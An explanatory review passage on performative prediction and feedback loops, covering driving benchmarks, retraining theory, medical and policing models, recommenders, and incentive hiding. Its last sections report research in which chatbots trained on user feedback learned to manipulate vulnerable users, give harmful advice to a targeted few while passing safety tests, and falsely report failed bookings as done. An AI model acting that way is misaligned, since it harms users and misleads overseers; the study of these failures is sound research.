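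Distance from the human's path is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven systems. The system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst score on Bench2Drive's routes, and the correlation between distance error and driving score was weak (−0.36, where −1 would be ideal) and not statistically significant. The paper also cites a finding that a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration could match the best distance scores on a popular dataset. The network couldn't see the road, so it relied on the same continuity as the brake-light rule.

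A newer test, NAVSIM, scores a four-second plan on progress, collisions and whether the car leaves the road. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that it ranked 25 of 28 pairs of systems in the same order as Bench2Drive. But the planner SafeDrive fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. The researchers attribute the drop to excessive caution, which closed-loop tests can penalize as slow driving. This explanation is doubtful, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it. The Bench2Drive scores in this comparison also exclude slow driving, which is measured separately.

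The most recent comparison is less reassuring. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested planners on NAVSIM and on two closed-loop simulators, AlpaSim and HUGSIM, which rebuild real scenes and render what the car's camera would see from its new position. Lao Siji is also the name of their own system, which they adapted from the open-source driver-assistance model openpilot.

| Planner | NAVSIM (open loop, out of 100) | AlpaSim (closed loop, out of 1) | HUGSIM (closed loop, out of 1) | Trained in AlpaSim? |
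|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | No |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | Yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | Yes |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | No |

The three planners with the best open-loop scores all did badly in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly because those planners had never trained on its rendered images. On HUGSIM, where none of the planners had trained, WA-JEPA did as well as the two that had trained in AlpaSim.

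Gao and colleagues' step-by-step results for their own system are better evidence about the policy's influence. After training on human logs alone, the policy scored 0.766 in AlpaSim. They then ran five DAgger-style rounds, in which a program with access to the map computed how to steer back from positions the policy had reached. The score rose to 0.908, and the number of scenes with a score of zero fell from 91 to about 35 out of 433. The team also used these scenes to develop the system, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

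The pattern of improvement fits the theory well. The teacher corrected only steering, and failures from leaving the road or route fell from 56 to 16, while front collisions that were the policy's fault stayed at about 15. A policy trained for longer on human logs had the best open-loop distance error in its group but more at-fault failures.

Even AlpaSim is only partly closed-loop. The camera view responds to the policy, but the other cars in these tests replay their recorded movements. Gao and colleagues tried making the policy stop in the same place and for the same length of time as the human driver had. When it set off slightly late, a replayed car could hit it from behind, though a real driver would probably have waited.

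Replayed traffic can also make bad driving look safe. In an example from Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a policy cuts in front of another car. The other car continues along its recorded path, though a real driver might brake or swerve. A simulator with reactive traffic could represent both cases if its drivers react like real ones.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads its own earlier messages, commands and reasoning before each new step. If it learned from a stronger model's logged runs, an early mistake gives it a history unlike any in the log. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) therefore has the student model start a task and an expert model take over at a random turn. The student then trains on the expert's continuations. This takes fewer resources than full DAgger but lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

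*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes the student and teacher models turn by turn and has the teacher label the situations that come up. On software-engineering tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 27.3%, more than representative published agents with 8 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter version solved 29.8%, more than one published system with 32 billion. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training method because different groups built the systems, but the paper also reports consistent gains on a separate set of held-out tasks.

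These methods address compounding error, but they don't necessarily prevent self-delusion. Suppose an agent learns from logs of programmers who already knew where each bug was. In those logs, an edit to a file is strong evidence that the bug is there. If the agent edits a file on a guess, it may then continue as though it had found the bug. A teacher model that sees only the same history can't provide evidence that the guess was wrong, but a failed test might.

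## Where does repeated retraining on self-shaped data lead?

When a deployed model does worse than its test predicted, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. The new log includes the world's response to the model, but retraining on it doesn't fix the problem in the road example. After the launch, the log shows 35 minutes for Road B and 15 for the empty Road A, so the retrained app sends all 1,500 drivers back to A. Road A then takes 30 minutes while B takes 20, so the next version sends everyone to B again. Each version fits the log it learned from but mispredicts the next morning's travel times. If the company retrains every night, trips average 32.5 minutes, longer than before the app existed.

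The switching depends on how many people use the app. If only 400 drivers used it and everyone else stayed on A out of habit, B would take 24 minutes and A would take 26. The retrained app would still recommend B, and nothing would change. The switching starts above 500 users, when sending them all to B makes it the slower road.

### Stable and optimal splits

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt founded the study of performative prediction with a 2020 paper that makes this problem precise. Perdomo and colleagues call the loss that a model incurs on the data it brings about, Risk(θ, D(θ)), its *performative risk*. They then distinguish two kinds of good model:

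- A *stable point* is a model θ_S that does at least as well as any other model on the data that θ_S itself brings about. Retraining on those data gives no reason to change it.
- An *optimal point* is a model θ_O with the lowest performative risk, when each model is judged on the data that it would bring about.

| Cars on A / on B | Time on A | Time on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 500 (stable) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
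| 875 / 625 (optimal) | 23.75 | 26.25 | 24.8 |

The optimal split has a lower average travel time, but retraining would undo it. A would be 2.5 minutes faster in the log, so the next app would send everyone there. A single driver who moves from B to A does save 2.5 minutes, but the move delays the other drivers by 2.5 minutes in total, and the log contains only the saving.

As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, an engineer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it brings about. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have brought about.

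The company could reach the stable split by moving drivers gradually. Suppose it moves 15 cars to B each night for every minute by which B was faster. It would move 150 cars on the first night, 105 on the second and about 74 on the third, and the number on B would approach 500. This is a form of what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated gradient descent. It ends at 25 minutes rather than 24.8 because it follows only the slope in the log.

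### When retraining settles down

In a simpler example, the only number to learn is a firm's published forecast θ of how much house prices will rise this year, in percent. High forecasts encourage people to buy, so the actual rise averages 10 + 0.5θ. Under squared error, the best forecast for any log is the average rise in it. Starting from a forecast of 0, repeated retraining gives 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, halving the distance to 20 each time.

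If the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep growing. If it is −0.5, meaning that high forecasts discourage buyers, the forecasts swing above and below about 6.7 and gradually settle there. At −1, they alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general theorem about when retraining converges. It has three conditions:

- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*: changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one into the other.
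- The loss is *γ-strongly convex*: as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- The loss is *β-smooth*: its gradient changes by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. This is because moving the model by a distance d moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most βεd/γ. This is less than d when ε < γ/β, so each update is smaller than the last.

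For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. In the house-price example, ε is the size of the coefficient, which is why retraining converges when the coefficient is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the conditions is dropped, there are problems on which retraining never settles. The route app lacks strong convexity. For fixed travel times, the average trip time changes linearly with the share of drivers on B, so the best share is nearly always 0% or 100%. Even at the stable split, a tiny error in the logged times would lead the retrained app to send everyone to one road.

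The sensitivity condition often fails too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that data can jump when people act on a prediction only after it crosses a threshold. Suppose a town closes its beach whenever the forecast chance of an accident is at least 50%, and an accident always happens if the beach is open and never if it is closed. A forecast of 100% produces no accident, so retraining gives 0%, which produces an accident, and the forecast keeps alternating between the two. No forecast is stable. Under squared error, the best fixed forecast is 50%, although the real chance is then zero because the beach is closed.

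Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map by a model's predictions rather than its parameters, which suits networks better because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the house-price example with a coefficient of −1, averaging all past years gives a forecast of 10, then stays at the stable point of 5.

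Averaging doesn't solve the route app's problem, however. If the app used the average times from all past mornings, it would end up sending everyone to A on about two mornings in three and to B on the rest. The average trip would take 31.7 minutes. The app's estimates would be accurate on average, but it would still send everyone the same way each morning.

### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

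The house-price forecast of 20% is exactly right, but prices would have risen only 10% if the firm had forecast 0%. A *self-fulfilling* prediction helps to bring about what it predicts, while a *self-negating* one helps to prevent it. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a forecast that a patient will die. Such a forecast can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. Their readmission forecast is self-negating because it triggers preventive care, and it looks inaccurate because that care prevents readmissions.

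A model can score better by exaggerating. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance in one group and a 30% chance in another. Publishing a forecast moves the chance further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%. The stable forecast for the first group is 75%, which matches the real chance after publication. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 83%, although the real chance is then only 77%. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it raises the event's chance from 75% to 77%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The average squared error across both groups falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

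Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points are close together when influence is weak. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. Both kinds of point are defined by the model's loss. If the loss measures prediction error, a model can meet either definition whether or not the outcome was good for anyone.

### Accurate models that harm patients

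An accurate medical model can still lead to deaths if doctors use it to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model of six-month survival and then treats only the patients with the best forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit.

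With invented survival rates and two groups of equal size, the results might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It improves because the untreated patients now die more often, as the model predicted.

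A check of *calibration*, or whether forecast probabilities match actual rates, would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it makes no difference to outcomes. Either the treatments stay the same, or they change only for patients on whom treatment has no effect.

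Retraining would hide the harm again. The new model would learn the 30% figure, so it would be calibrated and have an AUC of 0.70. It would also recommend the same treatments, so it would be a stable point. Since no patient with a fast-growing tumour now gets radiotherapy, later logs would contain no evidence that it helps them.

A hospital that watches only the AUC might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is saving lives. If the model directs an effective drug to high-risk patients who previously went without it, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls.

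These results come from proofs and numerical experiments, not patient records. The proofs assume that patients fall into two groups and that the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. In the experiments, harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The experiments make the problem plausible in practice but don't show how common it is.

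*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical case. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If that excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. ECMO might later improve enough to help them, but the hospital wouldn't find out.

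A self-fulfilling prediction can block learning even if it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such predictions "operative". For example, a patient might die after doctors predict death and withdraw treatment, but would have died even with treatment. The record would look the same if treatment could have saved the patient, so it can't show whether the doctors were right.

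### Predictive policing and the loop in the record

A model that determines what gets recorded can also distort its future data without changing the world. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study a police force that sends one officer each day to one of two areas. The chance of choosing an area equals its share of the recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds it to that area's record. They assume that patrols don't deter crime, so the true crime rates never change.

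Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. A sensible split would send about 52% of patrols to B, but with repeated retraining B's share approaches 100%. Recorded crime grows slightly faster in B, so B gets more patrols, which then record still more crime there.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the force would never learn that they do. The long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the starting records. If each area starts with one recorded incident, A's eventual share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

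Including crimes that residents report in the data reduces the problem, because police don't need to be there to record them. Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated crime would put 56.7% of the force in the first area. Using only incidents that officers discovered, the model eventually assigned everyone there. When reported and discovered incidents had equal weight, their formula gives about 60%. This error is much smaller, but the result depends on the generous assumption that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

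Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for discovered incidents. If 90% of patrols go to A, the force should discard 90% of the incidents officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, they then add the same number of incidents to the record on average, since 90% × 10% equals 10% × 90%. This worked in their simulations, including with a version of the commercial program PredPol, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. The correction may fail if police discover crimes more easily in one area than in another.

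### Models trained on their own outputs

Similar loops arise when people publish a model's outputs and developers collect them as training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) consider a model that labels photos of women in healthcare as doctors or nurses. In the training data, two-thirds of the labels are "nurse", and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two jobs. A model that always picks the most likely label labels every woman a nurse. If 80% of new labels come from this model and 20% from people, 93% of the new labels are "nurse". A model that picks labels at random in the same proportions as its training data keeps the share of "nurse" labels at two-thirds.

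They proved a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with labels from the model. If training changes the bias by at most δ relative to the training data, and δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total change never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m.

When the model supplies 80% of the labels, the limit is 5δ, no matter how many rounds there are. A steady supply of human data therefore keeps the accumulated bias small, provided that each round of training adds little.

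Their experiments mostly agree with this. One image classifier started with data in which half of the pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved because it had more data. Another model labelled people's genders in photos of activities such as cooking. In categories where 70% of the people were women, it labelled 90% of them as women before retraining and 97% after 16 rounds.

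The results for text depended on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, complete sentences and then retrained it on a mixture of its own completions and human ones. When it sampled from the likely next words, the average number of quotation marks, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the estimated limit. But the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with this search method, so a feedback loop doesn't necessarily make every bad trait worse.

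The models were small, and the prompts and photos always came from the same human source. In reality, a popular model may also change which photos people take and what they write about.

### If the engineer knows the response

An engineer who relies on retraining learns how the world responds to a model only after deploying it. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, show that an engineer who already knows how the world will respond can learn from the original log alone. Their method recalculates each model's expected error on the data that deploying it would produce. For the responses they study, the method needs enough original data but no trial deployment.

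In one of their examples, a pessimistic prognosis makes a patient's disease more likely to progress. Suppose it halves the patient's chance of avoiding progression. Bad news then raises a 40% risk to 70%. Telling this patient that the disease will progress is wrong 30% of the time, while saying that it won't is wrong 40% of the time. The most accurate model therefore predicts progression, which raises the patient's risk. In their experiments with very strong effects, the method reached up to 100% accuracy by predicting labels that its own predictions had made certain.

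Rough knowledge of the response leaves an error that more data can't remove. The response in their main model has four parameters. If the engineer knows only a range for each, and the widths of the ranges add up to w, any learning method can, with probability at least one half, end up with at least w/4 more error than the best model. This is a more precise version of the two-towns argument. Knowing the response doesn't guarantee that retraining will work. When Kirev and colleagues simulated it on credit data, retraining reached the best model under one response but alternated forever between two models under another.

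A company might instead test its model on a small group first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a company that tries out a route app in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the people in the trial make the predictions look right, but the wider population proves them wrong. The app in the road example would pass such a trial because its forecast fails only when many drivers follow it.

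Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the trial. The limits depend partly on the share of people who change their behaviour because of the predictions, and they loosen as that share grows. They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, where assigning more job seekers to training programmes loosens the limits.

Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats each new dataset as a mixture in which a share α comes from a source the model can't affect. Retraining can then converge even when the rest of the data respond more strongly to the model, because the condition for convergence relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share in any round. Suppose the forecast θ has no effect on half of all house sales, and prices in those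 sales rise by 10% on average. Even if prices in the rest rise by 10 + 1.2θ, the overall average is 10 + 0.6θ, and retraining converges to 25.

If the outside source keeps changing, so does the stable point. Lee and Zrnic's upper limit on the total extra loss grows with how far the stable point moves. Retraining on recent data works well if the stable point moves slowly, but can leave the model permanently behind it if the point moves quickly and unpredictably.

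### How realistic are the assumptions?

The mathematics is solid, but few studies have tested its assumptions in the real world. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that most experiments use partly simulated data. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records from 18,357 people but simulated the applicants' responses. Each applicant adjusted three features, such as the number of open credit lines, by an amount proportional to ε. Retraining converged when ε was small and failed when it was large. The theorem's condition held only at ε = 0.01. Repeated gradient descent also converged at small values of ε, although none met that method's stricter condition. So retraining can work without the theorem's guarantee, but the simulated applicants were designed to respond smoothly.

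The basic framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. The experiment on X's feed is evidence against this, because after the algorithm was switched off, people seemed to keep following accounts it had led them to. Some later work, including that of Rodemann and colleagues, lets the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model.

Each deployment reveals another value of the distribution map, a benefit of retraining that the convergence theorems don't use. After one morning with everyone on A and another with everyone on B, the route company has two travel times for each road. If it assumes that travel time rises linearly with traffic, it can work out both congestion formulas and, from them, the optimal split of 875 and 625. But if it rained on the second morning, the formulas will be wrong, because the company will mistake the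 effect of the rain for the effect of its app.

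## Does hiding influence stop a learner from exploiting it?

The missing response, so far described as a defect that engineers would like to repair, may also protect people. A news recommender can get more clicks by choosing better articles or by changing its readers to be easier to please. On a fixed log, only choosing better articles can raise its score. Some safety researchers would therefore leave certain kinds of influence out of training on purpose.

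The alternative is to penalize manipulation directly, but then someone must specify which changes in a person's tastes or beliefs are bad. Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to score every possible side effect. They propose managing the learner's incentives instead, so that it has nothing to gain from changing people by any method.

A learner can cause harm through its influence even if it has no incentive to exploit that influence. The route app, for example, caused a traffic jam that it had no incentive to cause.

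### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain, and *hidden* if not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, the incentive to train on test answers is always present, because doing so would improve any model's test score, but engineers hide it by withholding the test set.

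A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of too little data or bad luck, so good behaviour doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden.

Training offline on a log is a common way to hide incentives for influence, but Krueger and colleagues warn that it may be brittle. Engineers who don't realize that their training method hides these incentives might reveal them by changing the method, even if they keep the same performance metric.

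### A bad prediction that pays off later

Two tests are simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers each round with no information to go on. Both numbers average zero, so the best predictions for the current round are both zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

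Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zeros every round gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to that error but removes the 1 that came from the first number, which leaves 1.25. A learner that does this makes its future targets easier to predict by giving a worse answer now, so it fails the test.

In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

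| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but reduces it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because it is giving up current reward to improve its later situation.

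Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often failed, and shorter intervals made failure more likely. Each learner's own training still used the same scoring rule.

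Failures occurred even when the population was ranked after every round on that round's reward alone. This ranking still favours cooperators, despite seeming too short-sighted to do so, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round. Habitual cooperators therefore earn 0 while habitual defectors earn −0.5, although any cooperator could have earned more by defecting.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, sometimes failed for a similar reason, even without a population. It estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent tends to repeat its moves, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and most of its defection follows defection, which can make the two estimates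 nearly equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time.

These failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result proves that a learner set to ignore the future can still act as if it cared about it, but gives little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

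Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy every round. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner, which may be its rival in the ranking. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners in both tests, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten agents ranked after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

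### A toy news site

They then simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing an article always made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who were interested in what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender therefore always influenced its users, and they tested whether population-based training would increase that influence.

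In 20 trials, population-based training with 20 recommenders ranked on accuracy raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. Users' interests and the mix of people using the site also changed faster, and users' interests changed more overall. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it caused less.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can respond to the incentive. That is plausible, but accuracy also rises when users become more predictable, so an accuracy threshold doesn't show that the recommender was accurate before it began influencing users. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the user base changing faster than individual interests.

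Context swapping didn't work here. The copies of the site drifted apart, so what a recommender learned about one set of users might be wrong for the next. When another group later repeated the experiment, swapping reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually the recommenders became more accurate and caused more drift.

### Ordinary practices that reveal the incentive

Few companies use population-based training on their live users, but many do something similar by hand. Suppose a company trains ten recommenders on the same log, and all ten do equally well on held-out clicks. One happens to show slightly more content that provokes outrage, which makes people check the site more often after three weeks. Scores on the log don't reflect this effect, but results from a month-long live test do, so the company deploys that recommender. If the company then trains ten variants of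 the winner and repeats the process, it can select for influence that none of the training runs rewarded.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with this structure. A team at Meta developed chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Reinforcement learning optimized only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so no reply could earn credit for what the user said next. But the team compared new versions by measuring engagement in seven-day live tests. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbots and up to 19.4% in how much they used them. The team also used live engagement to choose between two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

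None of this shows that the chatbots manipulated anyone. Better replies also increase engagement, and the chatbots became much better at following instructions. Eight releases also give selection little to work with. But the tests would have favored chatbots that increased engagement, whether through better replies or manipulation.

Tuning a system directly for long-run engagement makes the incentive easier to see. A recommender rewarded for next month's clicks is also rewarded for anything it did this month to make those clicks more likely, including changing what people like.

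Moving from logs to online reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because the learner then trains on what happens after its own actions. Companies have a good reason to do this. When Nie and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same starting point, the one trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6% deeper engagement than the one trained on conversations with earlier versions. The newer conversations also contain more of the latest version's influence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so evaluators shouldn't treat each request as independent.

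### Modelling the change and penalizing it

If an incentive is so easy to reveal by accident, it may be safer to model the influence and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before deployment, in three steps:

1. Train a model of users on the log, which records what each person saw and chose. The engineer assumes a formula for how preferences lead to choices, and the model learns how preferences change.
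2. Simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compare this with changes that seem safe.
3. Train the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe changes.

Carroll and colleagues use two rough standards of safety. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call *natural preference shifts*. If x_t is the item a user chooses at step t and u_t represents the user's preferences, the product x_t · u_t measures how much the user values the item. The distance from a safe path is the average total of

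x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe.

It is large when people enjoy what they choose now but wouldn't have enjoyed it with the preferences on the safe path.

They tested the method on simulated users. The "short-sighted" recommenders in the table maximize the current step's score, while the "long-term" ones use reinforcement learning to maximize the total:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
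|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. Users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty fixed most of this but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

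The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum of the three columns, so their higher sums mainly show that the optimization worked. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would have an incentive to manipulate users. Real users may be harder to influence, or may change in ways the model can't represent.

The results in the table relied on access to the simulated users' true dynamics. A company would have only a model learned from its log, and the researchers tested this case too. For a penalized recommender trained inside such a model, the estimated total value was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For an unpenalized one, the estimate was 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, but they badly understated the harm from the unpenalized recommender. One likely reason is that a manipulative recommender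 takes users into situations that are rare in the log.

A harder objection is that somebody must decide which changes in preference are legitimate. Suppose one person goes from gardening videos to gambling streams, while another goes from beginner's French to reading Proust. Both changes might look equally bad when measured against the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed, and they accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete. A random recommender isn't an obvious standard either, since few people would have learned French from random videos.

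*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much and how fast people's preferences change, relative to a baseline policy. It acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. The limits would allow some growth, but someone would have to set them, and a company that profits from engagement has a reason to set them high.

### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

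Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid judging which changes are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and give political beliefs as a possible example. An agent with a *path-specific objective* gets no credit for benefits it produces by influencing the delicate part. The engineer calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed under some default action or policy.

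In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It doesn't try to keep the person in place, as an agent penalized for changing the person's position might.

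Replay on a log makes a similar calculation for every input at once, with the logging policy as the default. A path-specific objective applies the no-influence assumption only where the engineer wants it. When Farquhar and colleagues reran the toy news site, they treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender benefit from earning users' loyalty. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary population-based training, while accuracy and the change in loyalty were about the same.

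Users' interests still drifted in that simulation. Users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, *stability*: actions that aren't aimed at the delicate part must be unlikely to harm it. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting is also radicalizing, so a recommender that only looked for interesting content would radicalize that user without any incentive to do so. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

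Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before a chatbot's reward model scored it, so using emojis could not directly raise the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages.

Path-specific objectives also need a causal map of the world and a way to observe delicate things such as beliefs. Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't determine the effect along one path, so the engineer must rely on a simulator or further assumptions. Somebody also has to choose what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

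### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Hiding long-term effects doesn't stop a learner from manipulating users if manipulation is rewarded immediately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, in conversations of only one or two turns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. When simulated users approved of encouragement to take drugs or steal, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to say the booking had gone through.

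The researchers then set up the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, but behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. This version scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity.

The attempted remedies helped only partly. Ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

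Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it. The experiments therefore show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. As evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make models better at misleading evaluators about whether their answers are correct.

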